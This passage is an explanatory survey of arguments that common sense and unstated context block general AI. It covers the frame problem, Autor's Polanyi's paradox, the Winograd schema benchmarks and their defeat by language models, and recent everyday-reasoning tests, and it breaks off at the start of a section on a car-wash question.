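# Context and common sense as obstacles to general AI: the argument and its record

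## The argument: why tasks with unstated details are thought hard to automate

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, common sense means the everyday knowledge and judgement about objects, people and events that nearly all adults share and seldom state. People use it to fill in the many details that most instructions leave out. Computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s, when John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, wrote an early paper called "Programs with Common Sense". Slow progress since then led a number of computer scientists, philosophers and economists to argue more broadly that tasks with unstated details are hard to automate, and that this difficulty is an obstacle to general AI, a single system able to do most of what human intelligence can do. Some of them thought the work would take a long time, while others thought it would never succeed.

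### The shelf

The instruction "reorganise this shelf", given for a household shelf with 5 tiers and 30 objects, doesn't specify which tier each object should go on. There are 5^30, or about 9 × 10^20, ways to assign the objects to tiers, even ignoring their left-to-right positions. A computer checking a billion assignments every second would need nearly 30,000 years to check them all.

The task is difficult because the instruction contains no measure of "better", not because that number is large. If someone supplied a measure, as a score for each object on each tier, and the best arrangement were simply the one with the highest total, a program would only have to compare 5 scores for each of 30 objects, or 150 numbers in all. Limits on space and weight would complicate the calculation, but engineers have good methods for problems of that kind and size.

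A person asked to tidy a shelf of thirty objects fills in the unstated details without noticing. The glass bowl is fragile, so it should not sit at the edge of the top tier. Someone uses the coffee grinder every morning, so it belongs within easy reach. A small plastic cup is the only sign of a two-year-old, but the bleach still has to go where a child can't get at it. The pile of letters belongs to a flatmate who may not want them touched. The grey metal bracket could be rubbish or part of the boiler, so it makes sense to ask about it, but asking about all thirty objects would be more annoying than leaving the shelf alone.

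The shelf task is underspecified, meaning that its instruction allows several readings or lacks information the worker needs to finish. It is also context-dependent, meaning that doing it correctly depends on facts about the situation that the instruction does not mention, such as the child in the house. It is common sense that bleach harms children. Knowing how hard to grip a wet glass is closer to tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. These overlap in practice, and much of the literature treats them as one thing, but a machine could have one and lack another.

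A machine may also have a fact and fail to use it at the right moment. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to make effective use of ordinary experience in pursuit of ordinary, practical goals. They complain that researchers spent decades collecting facts and built what amount to "fact calculators", which draw a conclusion once a user has decided which premises matter and entered them. Such a system could answer correctly that bleach is poisonous and still put the bottle on the bottom tier. On their account, people mostly get through the day by routine and use common sense when something unexpected interrupts it. If they are right, a high score on a quiz about everyday facts is weak evidence that a machine will behave sensibly in a kitchen.

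### McCarthy's two kinds of situation

McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, described the difficulty in general terms by contrasting two situations a reasoner can face. In one, the "bounded informatic situation", someone has decided beforehand which phenomena to take into account. In celestial mechanics, for example, an astronomer calculates a comet's path from Newtonian gravitation and leaves out the gas streaming off the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. McCarthy thought that nearly all AI programs up to that time worked within limits that a person had set for them.

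In the "common sense informatic situation", the known facts are incomplete, there is no prior limit on which other facts may bear on the goal, and even the kinds of phenomena that count may be undecided. McCarthy illustrates this with an exam question that asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants them to measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom. A student might instead drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare the length of its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. Grading these answers requires knowledge of the law of falling bodies, but also of roofs, shadows, string and janitors, and no one could have listed all of that in advance. Even applying the physics requires common sense, since Galileo's law is no use to someone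 who doesn't know that a building has a top from which things can fall.

People handle such cases by guessing that the considerations that look relevant are the only relevant ones, and then solving the smaller problem. For the shelf, they consider fragility, frequency of use and the child, and ignore the colour of the wall. McCarthy argued that human-level AI requires machines that simplify problems this way themselves. He described two routes to human-level AI, copying the human intellect and analysing the problems that the world presents, and expected both to succeed eventually. But he expected any approach to face the same difficulties, including approaches unrelated to the mathematical logic he favoured.

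### What an action changes, and what it needs

McCarthy tried to write common sense down as sentences of logic from which a program could draw conclusions. In 1969, he and Patrick Hayes found that this approach almost immediately had difficulty with facts so obvious that nobody would think to state them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour. After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place. If someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer can add a sentence saying that it doesn't, and another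 saying that painting an object leaves it where it was. With m actions and n facts, this takes up to m × n axioms of no change. A program that records 10 properties for each of 30 objects and has 20 available actions could need up to 6,000 of them, including one stating that lifting a bowl does not change the colour of a coffee grinder. The frame problem, in its narrow sense, is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without writing out all these axioms.

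The qualification problem is that no one can list all the conditions that must hold for an action to succeed. In McCarthy's example, a person crossing a river in a rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Including these conditions makes a rule for crossing by rowboat nearly unusable, and anyone can still think of more. In ordinary life, people leave such conditions out. For instance, no travel agent mentions wearing clothes, which McCarthy noted is a precondition of air travel.

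Both difficulties invite the same remedy, a default rule with exceptions. For the frame problem it takes one line:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s))

Under this rule, if fact f holds in situation s, and action a is not abnormal with respect to f in that situation, then f still holds after the action. The designer now states only the exceptions. For example, painting an object is abnormal with respect to its colour, and so is moving it into a pot of paint. In all other cases, the program assumes that nothing is abnormal. A similar rule lets it assume that a boat will work unless there is a sign of a fault.

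That assumption goes beyond classical logic, in which a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. Here, learning about the pot of paint removes the conclusion that the object is still red. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, and McCarthy's version of it is circumscription. In the web edition of his paper on the method, McCarthy (1996) described its results as conjectures, since they depend on a guess that the program has all the relevant facts.

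The guess can also go wrong in unintended ways. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. On the natural reading, the one abnormality is that the shot ends a life that would otherwise have continued. On a second reading, the one abnormality is that the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and the victim survives. A rule to assume as few abnormalities as possible gives the program no reason to prefer the natural reading. McCarthy had hoped that a simple theory of abnormality would cover every case, but reported that it "didn't work out when I tried it". Other logicians later found repairs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the narrow, technical frame problem as more or less solved.

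### Relevance

Philosophers had meanwhile taken up a wider problem under the same name, and it is the one that matters for the shelf. Suppose a robot stores its beliefs as a long list of sentences and takes a teacup from a cupboard. It must change its belief about where the cup is, but it can leave alone its beliefs about the room temperature and the teapot. If there was a spoon in the cup, it must also change its belief about where the spoon is. The problem is how the robot can find the beliefs that need changing without going through the whole list every time it moves an arm. Programmers usually had the machine update only what the action directly concerned, which is quick but misses indirect effects such as the spoon's change of place.

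The natural answer is that the robot should consider only what is relevant, but relevance depends on what the robot is doing. Taking out the cup matters when the robot is making tea because the cup can now be filled, and when it is cleaning the cupboard because this uncovers the patch of shelf underneath.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no set of rules can supply this. A programmer might write down which facts are relevant in which context, but the machine then has to recognise the context it is in, and it can do so only from the relevant features of the scene. Picking out those features takes a broader context, which the machine must also recognise. Dreyfus concluded that "the AI worker is faced with a regress of contexts". On the shelf, the height of the bleach matters because there is a child, and the plastic cup matters because it suggests a child, but only in a home where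 the adults don't keep such cups for picnics. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion from the observation that anything a person knows might turn out to bear on anything else. He likened the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

McDermott replied that people stop reasoning too early all the time and miss consequences they could have worked out, as beginners at chess do. A machine that stops somewhere and is sometimes wrong is therefore no worse off in principle. Fodor answered that this doesn't settle where the machine should stop. Both seem right, in that a robot doesn't have to consider everything, but its designers still have to work out when it should stop.

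The regress argument, however, is limited to systems that store knowledge as explicit sentences and choose among them by explicit rules, because somebody has to write the next rule at every level. A neural network that learns from examples what matters does not obviously need someone to do this, so the argument does not automatically apply to it, though some philosophers hold that neural networks face a version of the same problem. Dreyfus also had doubts about some alternatives to rules. He thought that the early robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, without stored descriptions, had avoided the frame problem instead of solving it.

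People who tried to write common sense down ran into trouble long before they reached any infinite regress. The largest attempt is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984. It holds millions of hand-entered pieces of knowledge and, by 2019, had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. Brachman and Levesque credit it with a vast and useful store of knowledge, but conclude that this line of work never produced a robust system with general common sense.

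In the 2010s, computer scientists looking back on the effort gave several reasons for the slow progress. Many parts of everyday life, such as how a teacher works out what a pupil has failed to understand, had no theory to write down. Everyday reasoning is also mostly plausible rather than certain, and nobody knew how to combine its many forms, such as reasoning from typical cases, from similar cases and from the absence of information. It was also hard to know how general to make a rule. "Put heavy things low" is good advice for a shelf, but it is unclear whether it covers a heavy thing that someone uses every hour, or one that a toddler could pull over.

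A few situations come up constantly, but there is a long tail of others that hardly ever do. A research team that covers the common ones gets encouraging results quickly, but each further improvement takes more work than the last because the remaining failures are all different. A household robot with half of common sense is of little use to anyone, so money and effort tend to go to projects that produce useful results at every stage.

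### Autor's argument from the labour market

The economist David Autor came to the same tasks by asking which kinds of work computers take over. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) starts from the premise that a programmer must understand every step of a task and write the steps down before a computer can do it. Computers therefore first took over tasks that explicit rules describe in full, such as running a payroll, alphabetising a list of names, or repeating one movement in an unchanging setting. Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had earlier called such tasks "routine". Cleaning hotel rooms may be dull, but it isn't routine in this sense, because the mess differs from room to room.

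Non-routine tasks fall into two groups at opposite ends of the pay scale. Abstract tasks require problem-solving, intuition, creativity and persuasion, and make up much of the work of managers and professionals. Manual tasks require adapting to a situation, recognising things by sight, understanding speech and dealing with people in person. Cleaners, cooks and home health aides mostly do manual tasks.

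Engineers cannot program a process they do not explicitly understand, and people do many things without knowing the rules they follow. Those things are therefore hard to program, however easy they are for people. Autor called this constraint Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that we know more than we can tell. Autor's examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. He also lists "developing a hypothesis or organizing a closet", and says computers are often less sophisticated than preschool children at such tasks. He thought the same principle explained Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easy for machines while a small child's perception and movement are hard.

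Employment had moved roughly as this account predicts. In the United States, four groups of middle-skill occupations (sales, office work, production work and machine operation) made up 60 per cent of employment in 1979 and 46 per cent in 2012, while high-skill and low-skill work grew. Middle-wage occupations also lost ground in all 16 European countries that Autor examined. He adds that trade, offshoring, weaker unions and other forces acted at the same time. The figures fit the claim that computers replace routine work. They are much weaker evidence about whether other work could ever be automated, because they reflect only what was worth automating with the technology of those decades.

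Autor described two ways engineers get around this difficulty. One is environmental control, which means simplifying the surroundings so that the machine needs less flexibility. Robots install windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position with a clean, empty frame. Technicians replace broken windscreens on the street, because removing the old glass and preparing a used frame takes more adaptability than any robot had. Cars also depend on environmental control, since they barely work off smooth surfaces and people have paved large areas of land for them. Autor considered Amazon's robotic warehouses and Google's early driverless car further examples.

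Environmental control would also work for the shelf. Someone could put a barcode on every object, mark out a slot for each, and give a robot a table matching objects to slots. That person would use common sense to decide where each object belongs, so the robot wouldn't need any. The robot would then reorganise the shelf perfectly until someone brought home an object that wasn't in the table.

The other way is machine learning. A programmer who cannot state the rule gives the computer many examples of people getting the task right, and an algorithm infers a statistical rule from them. Autor's example is recognising a chair, which any schoolchild can do. A programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but many chairs have no arms and some have no legs. If the programmer makes those features optional, the definition starts to include tables. A learning algorithm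 uses a large set of labelled pictures to work out which attributes make the label "chair" more likely, then applies the result to new pictures, so the programmer does not have to define a chair.

Autor then gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. Something is a chair because somebody built it for a person to sit on, and that purpose may be hard to infer from images, however many there are. A toilet and a traffic cone both look a little like chairs, but a person can rule out the cone by thinking briefly about its shape and human anatomy. In 2014, object-recognition programs mostly did not reason about what an object is for. Autor reports that some computer scientists expected more computing power and data to bring learned systems up to human level, while others suspected that such systems would only ever be right on average and would miss many of the most important exceptions.

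Developers now train models that read images on photographs together with captions and ordinary prose, rather than on labelled pictures alone. A user can show one of these models a traffic cone and ask whether it would make a comfortable seat. The model doesn't have to get the answer from the cone's shape, because people have written a great deal about what cones and chairs are for. Autor's particular ground for doubt, that pictures alone may not contain an object's purpose, therefore no longer applies. It is still unclear how well such a model would judge an object that nobody has written about, because only reasoning about bodies and shapes would help.

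Machine learning removes the first premise of Autor's argument, that programming a computer means telling it what to do. If that were so, people could not program a task they could not put into words. When a computer learns from examples, nobody has to state the rules, and whether it learns the right exceptions must be tested by experiment.

### Three claims of different strength

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that tasks that depend on unstated details have been hard to automate so far. The second is that nobody can automate them with hand-written rules. The third is that no computer can ever do them. Evidence for one of these claims is frequently not evidence for the others.

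The historical claim had strong support when Autor wrote, and he limited it to what computers could not currently do. It would no longer hold for reorganising shelves if a machine could reorganise unfamiliar ones about as reliably as a person, in homes that nobody had prepared for it. The claim's explanation, that unstated details make such tasks hard to automate, needs a separate test. If a robot chooses the right shelf for the glass bowl and then drops it, unstated details were not the obstacle. If a task with complete, explicit instructions stays hard to automate for decades, the cause must be something other than a lack of common sense.

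The claim about rules draws on Dreyfus's regress, the rowboat and the record of Cyc. A system of hand-written rules would count against it if the system coped with situations its designers did not foresee, in a setting as open-ended as a household. The success of a learned system would not count against it. For example, language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. If one of them answers everyday questions well, Dreyfus may still be right about rules, and Polanyi's paradox would explain why engineers had to turn to examples. Likewise, the failure of rules is no reason to expect learning to fail.

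The fullest recent argument that general AI is impossible is in Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's 2023 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023) summarises their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* before criticising it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the human brain is a complex system, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software. They say emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. They conclude that general AI is impossible because no complex system can be modelled in this way.

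In the technical sense used here, a complex system's behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging over time and place loses information about it. The argument bears on common sense if conversations and households are complex in this way. Past examples would then not be a fair sample of future ones, and a learning algorithm would have nothing sound to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith write of language that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". They add that the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially, and give the example of a machine that responds to an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

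Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, objects first to the word "impossible". He separates an epistemic "cannot", meaning that no one currently knows a method, from a logical "cannot", meaning that there could not be one. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the logical kind and compare their result to Alan Turing's halting-problem proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But according to Rapaport, they offer no proof, only a survey of existing methods and the opinion of eminent physicists that no sufficiently radical new mathematics will come. People could have said the same about physics before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus.

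Rapaport also denies that general AI requires emulating the brain. It only has to get results within the range of human performance, by whatever means, and those results need not be perfect, because human ones aren't. Every thinker, human or artificial, has to work from a partial model of the world, since attending to everything would make action impossible. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but Rapaport suggests that the more important question is whether there are fewer serious accidents.

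His point about proof seems decisive but narrow. General AI may still be out of reach in practice with present mathematics, which is roughly what he takes Landgrebe and Smith to have shown. His point about perfection matters more because it also applies to present methods. Exponentially growing errors ruin a long forecast, but they do much less harm to a robot that looks at the shelf again after every move, because it starts each move from a new observation. Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case with the cry for help and the bleach on the bottom tier, where one error is enough to cause harm. How rare such errors must be depends on the task and on what people would tolerate from a human worker, so no theorem about complex systems can determine the acceptable rate.

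A single computer system that did these tasks about as well as people do would refute the claim that machines cannot do them, but no number of failures could prove that claim. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that their thesis is about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human ability, and not about single jobs such as tidying shelves. That would be a fair reply, but in making it they would concede that a machine might handle the unstated details of tidying a shelf.

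## Working out what a pronoun refers to: the Winograd schemas

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", along with a version that replaces "feared" with "advocated". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. Grammar allows both readings in both versions, so readers choose between them by using what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit, none of which the sentence states.

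Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 that such pairs could serve as an exam for machines, and named them Winograd schemas. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, set out the full proposal in 2012. They wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. That test rewards deception, and a program can dodge hard questions with jokes and small talk. A Winograd schema question has only two possible answers, so a program can't dodge it and anyone can mark it.

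### Blocking the shortcuts

The best-known Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program must say what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A program that always picks the first noun, or the noun nearest the pronoun, gives the same answer to both versions and so gets one of them right. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such a program scores 50 per cent on average, the same as tossing a coin. To do better, a program has to respond to the word that changed.

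"The Winograd Schema Challenge" tries to exclude schemas in which the changed word gives away the answer by itself. It rejects "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative, because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. It replaces a racecar that zoomed past a school bus with a delivery truck, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. A good schema has to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably answer it.

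Levesque and his co-authors believed that a program would need common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life to pass the test. They thought McCarthy's approach of writing out that knowledge in a formal language was the most likely to work, but if statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it".

Some colleagues doubted that the test would measure what its designers wanted. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history whose co-authors include two of the designers, reprints an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent to Davis in February 2011. Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could work out how to pass. Vid Kocijan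 cites his own work as confirmation of Hovy's guess, since he was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

### From chance to 90 per cent

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis produced most of them in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and writing about three an hour. He abandoned many promising starts. "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish" failed because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The collection grew to 285 sentences, and researchers usually report scores on the first 273. People got 92 per cent right in one study and 96.5 per cent in another.

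The only competition, in 2016, began with a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems that the organisers had drawn from existing texts, without twins. Six systems took part, and the best got 58 per cent. Most of the others relied on stored knowledge, but their builders had entered only the facts needed for the published examples, and these systems did no better than chance on new ones. According to NYU's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers awarded no prize and did not hold the second round, which would have used real schemas.

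Kocijan and colleagues describe a later experiment that shows where the knowledge-based approach got stuck. In 2019 Arpit Sharma wrote a reasoning program that solved 84 per cent of the 285 sentences when a person translated each one into logic and supplied the background facts. When software did the translating, the same program solved fewer than half. Once a person has picked out the fact that large things don't fit into small ones, most of the trophy problem is solved. Sharma's program is therefore the kind of "fact calculator" that Brachman and Levesque complained about, and its results are better evidence that hand-written rules can't do such tasks than that machines can't.

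Another approach uses language models. In a simple version, a program writes the sentence out twice, once with each noun in place of the pronoun, and picks the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. In 2018 this got 63.7 per cent of the 273 sentences right. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reached 70.7 per cent in 2019. Researchers then raised scores by training models further on pronoun problems, and by November 2019 the best score was 90.1 per cent.

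### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reported that score in *WinoGrande* (2019), where they were trying to build a harder test. They suspected that models were exploiting patterns that even expert authors accidentally leave in the questions when they reuse a way of writing them.

They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, each pair built around a word from a randomly chosen how-to article so that the topics would vary. The workers wrote 77,000 questions. Other workers checked them, and about 53,000 survived. The team then removed the easy ones with an automatic filter called AFLITE, in four steps:

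1. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions, threw those questions away, and used the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on the lists for a random 10,000 questions, and had each one predict the answers to the rest.
3. They discarded questions that at least three-quarters of these predictions got right, up to 500 at a time.
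4. They repeated the training and discarding until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal.

A classifier this simple can only pick up broad regularities, so its success on a question suggests that the wording gives away the answer. One of the discarded pairs says that William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because he was very weak (or strong). A program can match the unflattering word to the unflattering description without knowing anything about climbing. The filter kept a pair in which Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he had less (or more) time to get ready for school.

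Filtering left 12,282 questions. People got 94 per cent of the test questions right, and the best model got 79.1 per cent after training on about 41,000 questions, including many that the filter had removed. Trained on only 640 questions, it scored 58.6 per cent. By 2021 a system trained on several common-sense tests together scored 91 per cent.

Kocijan and colleagues did not think this was progress in common sense, and they also found fault with the questions. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar and Robert with anxiety, and the program has to say who had terrible nerves, which it can do by word association. In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank were square, so the sentence already contains the answer. By their count, 56 per cent of the filtered questions had lost their twin and so lacked the protection that pairing gave.

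### Scoring by pairs, and other checks

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) restored that protection by giving a point only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right. Random guessing gets 50 per cent of single sentences right on average, but only 25 per cent of pairs. A program that ignores the changed word also gets 50 per cent of single sentences right, but no pairs.

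They applied this scoring to a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande, using only sentences that had a twin. They also deleted both nouns from each sentence, leaving nonsense such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had the model choose between the deleted nouns, in this case "the trophy" and "the suitcase". If the questions contained no giveaways, the model should have scored no better than chance on this test.

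| Questions | Single sentences | Pairs | Pairs with the nouns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Original set | 89.7% | 79.4% | 40.4% |
| Original set without word-association items | 89.5% | 79.1% | 34.4% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% | 31.1% |

Scores drop from single sentences to pairs partly because one error is enough to fail a pair. Anyone who gets 90 per cent of single sentences right will get between 80 and 90 per cent of pairs right, depending on how many of the errors fall in the same pair. A person who gets 92 per cent of single sentences right must get at least 84 per cent of pairs right. The stricter scoring therefore widens the gap between the model and people on the original set, but not dramatically.

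The model got 244 of the 272 sentences in the original set right, and it got both sentences right in 108 of the 136 pairs. Those 108 pairs account for 216 of the correct sentences, so the other 28 must be spread across the 28 failed pairs, one in each. In every failed pair, then, the model chose the same noun both times, as if the changed word made no difference.

The third row of the table is evidence against one popular explanation of the high scores, that the model relied on simple word association. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) questioned whether better scores meant real progress, and members of the same group identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable by such association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.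 Removing these sentences hardly changed the model's score. The scores with the nouns deleted show that subtler clues remained, but those scores are far too low to account for 79 per cent.

Elazar and colleagues thought that most of the success came from the extra training. Without it, the best of the older models they tested got 58 per cent of the original pairs right and 21 per cent of the WinoGrande pairs, which is worse than guessing. They argued that no training set can teach common sense, because there are too many facts to cover. A model might learn that steel is hard from a WinoGrande question about a steel property and a wooden one, and use this to answer a schema about a steel ball crashing through a table, but it would still have learned nothing about styrofoam.

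Larger models have since weakened that conclusion. GPT-3, after seeing at most a few dozen examples, got 88.3 per cent of the original sentences right, and GPT-4 got 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande in 2023, also from a few examples. Neither figure is a pair score. But if OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the public set of 1,267 questions, as most researchers do, it made about 158 errors. Even if each error was in a different one of the set's 284 pairs, GPT-4 would have got 44 per cent of the pairs right, well above chance. A model can evidently learn much of what it needs to answer these questions from ordinary text.

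A model could also have picked up the answers from its training text. The original schemas are on the web, and hundreds of articles repeat the trophy sentence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used a deliberately broad search and flagged 45 per cent of the Winograd sentences as possibly present in the training text. GPT-3's score was only 2.6 per cent lower on the rest, so copying can't explain most of it. For WinoGrande, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports little overlap with a public collection of web text containing 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), though companies also train on text that outsiders can't inspect.

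Rewording caused more trouble, at least for the models of 2020. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020), Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues swapped in synonyms and changed the number or gender of the nouns. People's answers stayed more consistent than the models' did. Someone who understands why the trophy doesn't fit should give the same answer if the sentence says "case" instead of "suitcase".

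Researchers still use WinoGrande, mostly to compare models. *WinoWhat* (2025), which introduces a reworded version, notes that developers frequently test new language models on WinoGrande. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) compares how models do on human and machine translations of the questions. Papers such as *FunDM* (2026) continue to cite the test.

### What a pass is evidence for

The original reasoning was that people need common sense to answer these questions, so a machine that answers them equally well must have it too. This holds only if there is no other way to get the answers. If a narrower method also works, the score alone can't show which method the machine used.

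A pass is stronger evidence of common sense when machines without it rarely pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine with common sense passes 95 per cent of the time. If a machine without it passes 1 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine has common sense by 95. If narrow methods raise that 1 per cent to 80, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, though a failure still cuts them to a quarter of what they were.

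Kocijan and colleagues conclude that they were wrong to think that pronoun problems require common sense. They point out that models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for that choice. The designers had considered requiring explanations but decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark them. The schemas also cover only a small part of everyday knowledge. For example, only one deals with what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts such as knitting. These are good reasons not to infer general common sense from a pass, although the evidence about explanations comes from models of 2022 or earlier.

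The outcome is also awkward for anyone who thinks that common sense is an obstacle to automation. In 2012 three specialists chose a task that people do using unstated knowledge, tried to block the shortcuts they could think of, and judged the task far beyond the technology of the time. Seven years later a model nearly matched people at it. Either the model had acquired some of the relevant common sense, in which case machines can learn common sense from text, or it had acquired none, in which case the task never required any and the knowledge people use for a task is a poor guide to what a machine will need.

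Kocijan and colleagues take the latter view, and still regard common sense as a major unsolved problem. Their position is consistent, but it makes predictions about particular jobs harder to defend. Someone who says that tidying or driving will resist automation because people use common sense to do it must also explain why no narrower method will work. The shelf example has at least the start of an explanation, since a schema comes with two candidate answers and a situation its author has already put into a sentence, whereas a robot in someone's kitchen has to work out both for itself.

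## Everyday questions with a missing or altered detail

A Winograd schema leaves out only what every reader is supposed to know. People who ask a chatbot for help may forget to mention a fact that the answer depends on, or may include a detail that turns a familiar question into a different one. Language models have gone wrong in both cases, by guessing when they should have asked for the missing fact and by answering the familiar question instead of the one they were given.

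### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

In the classic river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves them unattended, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. He takes the goat over and comes back, takes the wolf over and brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over and comes back, and then takes the goat over again.

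If the boat holds everything at once, the farmer can take all three across in one trip. Silvio Savarese's research team at the software company Salesforce reported that language models can miss this and give the solution to the original puzzle.

Memorisation would produce this mistake. A language model's training text probably includes many copies of the puzzle, nearly all followed by the seven crossings. The altered version differs by only a few words, so the old solution is still the most likely continuation unless the model gives those words a lot of weight. A program that searched through the possible moves would get it right, because the size of the boat is one of its rules. But one such error doesn't prove that a model can't work out a crossing, since a person who knows the puzzle well might also miss the change or take it for a typing mistake.

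SimpleBench is a set of 213 questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Each has six possible answers, so guessing gets about 17 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the testers instruct each model to "always pick the most realistic answer", run it five times and average the scores. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, got 41.7 per cent. A later SimpleBench leaderboard had GPT-5 Pro at 61.6 per cent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4 per cent. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 81.9 per cent.

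In September 2026 Tabbit (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent. That is above the human average but below the highest human score, which Tabbit lists as about 95 per cent. The human average is rough because it comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, and chance alone could move it by about 5 points either way. On this test, the best model therefore appears to have closed the 42-point gap of 2024 and drawn level with an ordinary person.

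### Marcus and Davis on why models fail

Around the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that progress of this kind does not amount to common sense. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and Davis helped design the Winograd schemas.

Davis had asked an OpenAI model of the time questions about physical situations. Its answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, but the moon always keeps the same face towards the Earth, so it would block the astronaut's view. The model also mixed up the upswing and downswing of a pendulum, and confused things moving apart with things moving together. The essay also describes faulty clips from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which struggled to show a person blowing out a candle or tearing a sheet of paper in half.

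Marcus and Davis think these systems lack an explicit model of the world, meaning a record of which objects exist, what properties they have, and how they move and persist over time. A video game engine keeps such a record. Sora produces only a stream of images, so it has no separate record of the sheet of paper to keep the two halves consistent. But Marcus and Davis don't think adding a game engine would be enough, because a simulation needs accurate shapes and positions, and people reason well without them. Someone carrying a full bowl of soup knows it will spill if they tilt it far enough, without knowing the bowl's dimensions. They once wrote detailed logical rules for reasoning about containers from incomplete information, and they admit the result was "hardly elegant".

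Critics of such essays reply that each published list of failures is soon out of date. Marcus and Davis acknowledge that the models of 2024 no longer made the specific GPT-3 mistakes they had published in 2020. They write that "any one example can be fixed," but that new ones keep appearing because nobody has found a robust solution.

New failures and the disappearance of old ones are both weak evidence about a model's common sense. If a model gets one everyday question in a hundred wrong, a critic who tries a thousand will find about ten failures. A model may stop failing a published example because its developers improved its reasoning, or because the answer is now in its training text. The astronaut on the moon is therefore a poor test of current models, since any model trained on the essay has also been trained on the correction. A better test uses fresh questions that need the same reasoning,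 mixed with similar ones where the obvious answer is right.

### Walking to the car wash

One failure that has had that kind of test involves a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

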